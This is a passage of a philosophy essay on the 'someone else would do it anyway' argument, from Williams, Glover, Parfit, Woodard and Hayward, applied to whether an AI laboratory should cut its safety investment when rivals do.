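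4. Whether an act is right depends only on the difference it makes to what happens.

So A may do it, and A ought to do it if the result would otherwise be worse overall.

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, gives the best-known example. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist replies that the research will go on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the research with greater zeal. According to Williams, a utilitarian has to say that taking the job is obviously right. Williams thinks many people would doubt that it is right at all.

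A rival's bad behavior makes the first premise true only if the rival would act in A's place. Suppose a customer wants one AI system this month and will buy it from any laboratory willing to skip the tests. If A turns the customer down, B makes the sale, and the public faces one untested system either way. In the running example, by contrast, B will cut its own safety investment whatever A does. If A cuts as well, it adds to the harm, because there will be two careless laboratories instead of one and the total will fall from 4 to 2.

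Replacement can also be uncertain. Suppose George would do 10 units of harm in the job and his more zealous replacement would do 12. Refusing reduces the expected harm if the chance that the replacement fills the post is below about 83%. The older chemist says he knows who would get the job, but people who use this argument often know much less about who would replace them.

The older chemist wants George to take the job partly because George would do the work less eagerly than the person who would otherwise get it. Anthropic has defended building frontier models on similar grounds, arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. This argument supports building frontier models, but it doesn't support cutting safety investment to stay at the frontier, since a laboratory that does so becomes more like the less careful developers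 whose place it meant to take.

The fourth premise is hard to reject when the act is a good one. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. You should clearly save the ten, because the miners will survive either way. Anyone who agrees that you can discount a good that others would do anyway needs a reason not to discount a harm in the same way.

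### Side effects and spirals

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the "someone else will" argument in a 1975 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He accepts that consequences decide the matter, but thinks people who make this argument usually overlook some of them. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for more useful research, while the person who takes the job instead might not have chosen useful work anyway. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard not to do the same outside work.

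Williams distrusts this kind of reply because people often appeal to remote effects they would find implausible if they didn't need them to reach a respectable conclusion. He also doubts that a utilitarian can give much weight to George's guilt. If taking the job is best before we count the guilt, George's belief that he has done wrong is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a utilitarian shouldn't encourage feelings that rest on it. Glover himself concedes that side effects don't always settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing.

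Glover thinks a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have mattered a great deal, and a leading AI laboratory is in this respect more like Russell than like George. Its choices can also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each act makes further acts of the same kind more likely. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it drops, and more people sell. Suppose that one of ten laboratories will cut its safety investment regardless, a second will cut once one has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten have cut. If the second laboratory holds out instead, the other eight never start. But this works only if the laboratories can see each other's choices before making their own, so holding out can't stop a spiral if they all choose simultaneously and only once.

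### Refusing to take part

Williams objects mainly to the fourth premise. If outcomes are all that matter, George is as responsible for what his replacement does as he would be for doing the work himself. Williams calls this negative responsibility. He thinks it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, an idea he connects with integrity.

In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot. He offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams objects to treating Pedro's killings as something Jim brings about through Pedro, since Pedro has intentions of his own, but he doesn't say that Jim should refuse.

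Glover names a related principle after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may have to accept that lies dominate the world but can refuse to contribute to them. Someone who accepts this principle can agree that an outcome is bad and still refuse to be the one who causes it. Glover objects that other people may suffer as a result, as the captives would if Jim refused to shoot. He also doubts the principle's assumption that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting someone else do it. He suggests that people find the principle attractive partly because they admire those who live by it, but one can admire Jim for being unable to shoot and still think that he should have.

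These objections are weaker in the customer's case. If A turns the customer down and B makes an equally dangerous sale, the public is no worse off, and A bears the loss from its refusal. The objections are much stronger if B's system would be more dangerous than A's.

The principle also has trouble when people could help each other to do less harm. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) discusses an example by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill, and each will kill three children without treatment. Each has one dose of a drug, and can either take it to prevent one of their own killings or give it to the other to prevent two of the other's. If each gives priority to reducing their own killings, they take their own doses and kill two children each. They would have killed only one each if they had treated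 each other.

### Harms that no single act causes

A's contribution can seem too small to matter, whether or not anyone would replace it. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, here one hundredth of the lost lunches.

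*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from an ethics course at Pomona College, includes a student's objection that one person's share of a collective harm may be too small to make their act wrong. For example, each driver in Los Angeles is responsible for only a tiny part of the city's pollution. The objection is weaker for a laboratory, because a small share of a very large danger can still be a serious harm.

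Dividing up the harm doesn't work when there is a sharp threshold and others have already crossed it. If your candidate will win an election by a thousand votes, your vote doesn't affect the result. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did. The laboratories would be in the same position if one careless laboratory were enough to cause all of the danger.

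In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that an act that harms no one by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, both shooters act wrongly, and A may act wrongly by cutting even though the danger would have been the same otherwise. Parfit soon changed his mind, writing in his 1988 draft that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together.

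Parfit's draft also allows that the group may act wrongly although neither member does. Frank Jackson defended this view with the example of heavy traffic in which everyone drives too fast. Any driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash, so each is right to keep up with the rest, but the drivers as a group ought to go slower. Alexander Dietz has argued that a group may be required to do something even though one member ought not to do her part, because she has special duties that the group doesn't share. A group obligation of this kind gives A a reason to propose an agreement, if there is time, but doesn't determine what A should do if B refuses.

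Felix Pinkert instead requires individuals not only to do what is best in the actual circumstances, but also to be disposed to do what would be best if others acted differently. If B cuts and keeping alone would lower the total, A does nothing wrong by cutting too, provided that it would have kept if B had. We can therefore criticise a laboratory that would have cut whatever its rival did. The requirement doesn't by itself remove the coordination problem, because two laboratories that would each have kept if the other had can still both cut.

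Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, asks whether people who always do what is right are guaranteed to bring about the best results they could achieve together. He argues that a suitably developed form of consequentialism can provide this guarantee in a broad class of cases. He thinks there is no such guarantee in other cases, and that consequentialists can accept this.

Fairness may give A a reason to keep even if it makes no difference, but only when others are doing their share, because those are the people a free-rider takes advantage of. If eight people offer to push a car that needs only six, anyone who slips away leaves the others to push harder. The Pomona notes point out that someone who cares about fairness may object to free-riding even when it burdens nobody. If B cuts, A doesn't exploit B by cutting too, so any complaint of unfairness has to come from someone else, such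 as a third laboratory that has kept.

### Theories that fail when everyone follows them

In the original game, self-interest is what Parfit calls "directly collectively self-defeating", because each laboratory does worse by its own standards when both follow self-interest than when neither does.

He denies that this refutes self-interest as a theory of rationality, because the theory concerns what individuals have reason to do and was never meant as a code for groups. It is consistent for A to cut, wish that both had kept, and campaign for a law that would force both to keep.

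Parfit thinks moral theories must meet a stricter standard, because a morality is supposed to be for everyone. We can test a moral theory by asking what would happen if we all accepted it and succeeded in doing what it requires. If each of us would then do worse at achieving the aims it gives us, the theory fails in its own terms.

Ordinary morality can fail this test because it gives people special duties to their own children, patients, employees or fellow citizens. Suppose two parents each have a child who faces a four-day illness and a ten-day one. Each parent can prevent either the shorter illness in their own child or the longer one in the other's child. Whatever the other parent does, protecting one's own child spares that child four days of illness. But if both parents do this, each child is ill for ten days. Each child would have been ill for only four days if both parents had protected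 the other's child.

Laboratories can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma without being selfish. Suppose the payoffs in the original table measure benefits to each laboratory's employees and customers, and the managers believe their first duty is to those people. Each laboratory will then cut because its managers think they should, and both groups will be worse off than if neither had cut. Act utilitarianism avoids this because it gives every agent the same goal, and Regan proved that agents who share one goal can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

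Parfit proposed revising ordinary morality rather than abandoning it. In Hammerton's account of the revisions, when following a rule would be self-defeating, everyone should ideally do whatever would best achieve the aims of each, but each person is required to do this only if enough others will. "Enough" means k, the size of the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating than they would if nobody cooperated.

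With two laboratories, k is 2, so both must keep. With ten, k can be less than ten. Suppose each laboratory that keeps lowers its own people's payoff by 2 and raises the payoff of each other laboratory's people by 0.6. If four laboratories keep, each gains 1.8 from the other three and ends up 0.2 worse off than if none had kept. If five keep, each gains 2.4 from the other four and ends up 0.4 better off. So k is 5, and a laboratory that expects at least four others to keep should join them.

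Parfit's revision in effect turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, with the drawback that A must now predict what B will do. Before the revision, A's special duties required it to cut whatever B did. Under the revision, A ought to keep if B will, and otherwise may put its own people first. If each laboratory expects the other to cut, both can cut without breaking the requirement, although neither has done what it ideally ought to do.

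Hammerton lists several philosophers who think that ordinary morality never needed the revision, because it already contains rules or assumptions that prevent such cases. Adams (1989) also rejects Parfit's claim that ordinary morality fails in its own terms. They have a point, since few people would think badly of parents who agreed to protect each other's children. But such an agreement helps only if each parent can rely on the other, and a laboratory cannot rely on a rival that is going to cut.

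### Doing one's part alone

Some philosophers think A can have a reason to keep that doesn't depend on what its own act achieves. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, calls a reason group-based if it comes from the value of something a group could do that includes the individual's act. In a Hi-Lo game, for example, each player has a group-based reason to choose the better option because that choice is part of the best combination for the two of them.

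Most philosophers who believe in group-based reasons, including Regan and Susan Hurley, accept what Woodard calls the willingness requirement: A has a group-based reason to do its part only if enough others are willing to do theirs. Sugden's version of team reasoning contains a similar safeguard. Woodard rejects the requirement because he thinks A can have a reason to play its part in a good pattern even if nobody else will.

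Woodard's main example is George. The best thing chemists could do together is to end this research, and George's part would be to refuse the job. The other chemists are unwilling, but Woodard thinks George still has a reason to refuse, strong enough that he ought to. In Woodard's retelling, the other applicants would do the job as well as George but no more zealously, so refusing is very bad for George but does no extra harm to anyone else. Woodard says that cases of this kind show most clearly that such reasons exist. Williams's original case is harder for Woodard, because there George's refusal would speed up the research.

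Woodard makes the idea less strange by comparing it with an individual's plans. A single cigarette does little harm, but a smoker who is trying to quit has a reason to refuse it because refusing is part of a worthwhile plan. Someone deciding whether to volunteer for six months doesn't rule it out just because she expects to lose motivation. We work out our options by asking what we could do, rather than what we predict we will do. Woodard thinks the same goes for groups. If every chemist could refuse, a moratorium is among their options, however unlikely it is.

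He admits that whether I stick to a diet depends partly on how seriously I take my reasons for dieting, while a stranger's choice usually doesn't depend on my reasoning at all. He replies that predictions are irrelevant to what the options are in both cases. This seems right, but it shows only that the moratorium is an option for the chemists together. George can choose only his own part, which is worth doing if the others will do theirs. If they won't, it isn't obvious that his part has any of the moratorium's value.

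The difficulty is greatest when acting alone is dangerous. Woodard says that unilateral arms reduction gets part of its value from the universal arms reduction it would belong to, even if no other country joins in. Glover had warned that a country that asks only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed. Under the willingness requirement, the country has no group-based reason to disarm, so this argument for disarming alone fails.

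Woodard avoids the conclusion that a country should disarm alone by weighing reasons against each other. The country can have a group-based reason to disarm and a much stronger reason not to, based on what would happen if it disarmed alone. Similarly, he thinks Jim has a group-based reason not to shoot, but that his reason to save nineteen people outweighs it. Woodard accepts that group-based reasons are usually weak when others won't cooperate, but he thinks they still exist.

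So the charge of recklessness doesn't refute his view. But A gets little guidance from the view until we know how strong these reasons are. Suppose keeping alone yields −4, so A lowers the total by 1 by keeping. If both kept instead of cutting, the total would rise by 4. A should keep if it counts this unrealised gain at more than a quarter of its full value, and otherwise it should cut. Woodard gives no way to determine this fraction, so a critic could say he sets it high for George and low for Jim to get the answers he already wants.

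There may also be too many group-based reasons, since any act belongs to many patterns that some group could carry out. Woodard considers limiting these reasons to cases where the others' unwillingness is unreasonable, but doesn't commit to this limit. With it, A's reason to keep would depend on B's motives. A would still have that reason if B was cutting out of greed, but might not if B was cutting because it reasonably feared that A would.

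### The altruist's dilemma

In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward argues that the conflict between these ways of thinking exists within utilitarianism itself. He imagines Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible and asks an organisation for advice. Henry would like to work for political reform, which would do enormous good but needs many people. The organisation says that too few will join, so he should earn money and give it to charity. Then Henry realises that many equally talented people have received the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, they might well have succeeded.

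Suppose there are ten such graduates. Political reform needs all ten and would do 100 units of good, while each could do 5 units through charity, for a total of 50 if all ten chose it. Henry should choose politics only if there is more than a 5% chance that all nine others will. If they choose independently, each would have to be about 72% likely to choose politics. If each were 50% likely to, the chance that all nine would join him would be only 0.2%.

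Hayward concludes that, under act utilitarianism, each of these graduates should choose charity, even if all of them are ideally rational altruists and know it. He then argues that utilitarian morality must include more than this. He thinks that if the organisation should persuade its followers to go into politics, they must already have had most reason to do so. Act utilitarianism doesn't provide that reason, so they must have a different kind of reason, based on the best thing they could do together.

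This argument overlooks a difference between the organisation and its followers. The organisation can influence ten people at once, while Henry can choose only for himself. So it can be right for the organisation to recommend politics even though Henry has no good reason to choose it before he hears the recommendation. The recommendation may then give him one. If all ten hear it and know that the others have heard it, each may become more than 72% confident that the rest will choose politics too.

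Hayward replies that advice can change what rational people should do only when their options are equally good, and that charity was already the better option. But charity was better only on the assumption that the others were as likely to choose it as not. Hayward himself notes that many game theorists reject this way of assigning probabilities. If the graduates have no basis for predicting what the others will do, act utilitarianism doesn't favor charity or any other option.

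Hayward himself thinks there are two kinds of utilitarian reason and that neither takes priority. One is a reason to do one's part in the best joint plan, and the other is a reason to do whatever has the best expected results given what others will probably do. When these conflict among people who all want to do good, he thinks there may be no single right answer. He proposes changing the people and their institutions until both kinds of reason favor the same act. He gives the example of solidarity in trade unions, whose members do better if they don't recalculate before every strike.

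He is less generous to someone whose partners clearly won't help. If others won't cooperate because they are immoral or stubborn, he thinks it is appropriate to predict their actions and respond accordingly. Henry's dilemma therefore differs from A's, unless B is also trying to do what is best and expects A to cut.

### What the laboratory should do on each view

The table assumes that A is certain B will cut, and that self-interested laboratories would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma in all three cases. Special duties here are duties to the people whose benefits a laboratory's payoff measures. The last column shows whether A could have used the view to reach a determinate verdict without knowing what B will do.

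| View | Keeping alone raises the total (2 to 4) | Keeping alone leaves it at 2 | Keeping alone lowers it (2 to 1) | Determinate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Cut | Cut | Cut | Yes |
| Special duties | Cut | Cut | Cut | Yes |
| Special duties with Parfit's revisions | Cut | Cut | Cut | No |
| Refusing to take part, whatever the cost | Keep | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Act utilitarianism | Keep | Either | Cut | Only in the first case |
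| Woodard's view | Keep | Keep | Depends on the weights | Not in the last case |

Woodard's row leaves out any loss to A beyond its effect on the total. Regan's co-operative utilitarianism gives the same answer as act utilitarianism here, because B isn't a co-operator and A can only do the best it can alone. So does Hayward's view, if B is simply selfish. Jackson's view also implies that A should do what an act utilitarian would, but that the pair has acted wrongly if both cut when both could have kept.

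For an act utilitarian, the answer depends largely on whether A is certain that B will cut. By the earlier calculations, any chance that B will keep favors keeping in the middle case, and a chance above 1/6 favors it in the last one. A laboratory that would profit from cutting has a motive to underestimate that chance, so it should ask whether the same evidence would convince it if cutting were going to cost it money.
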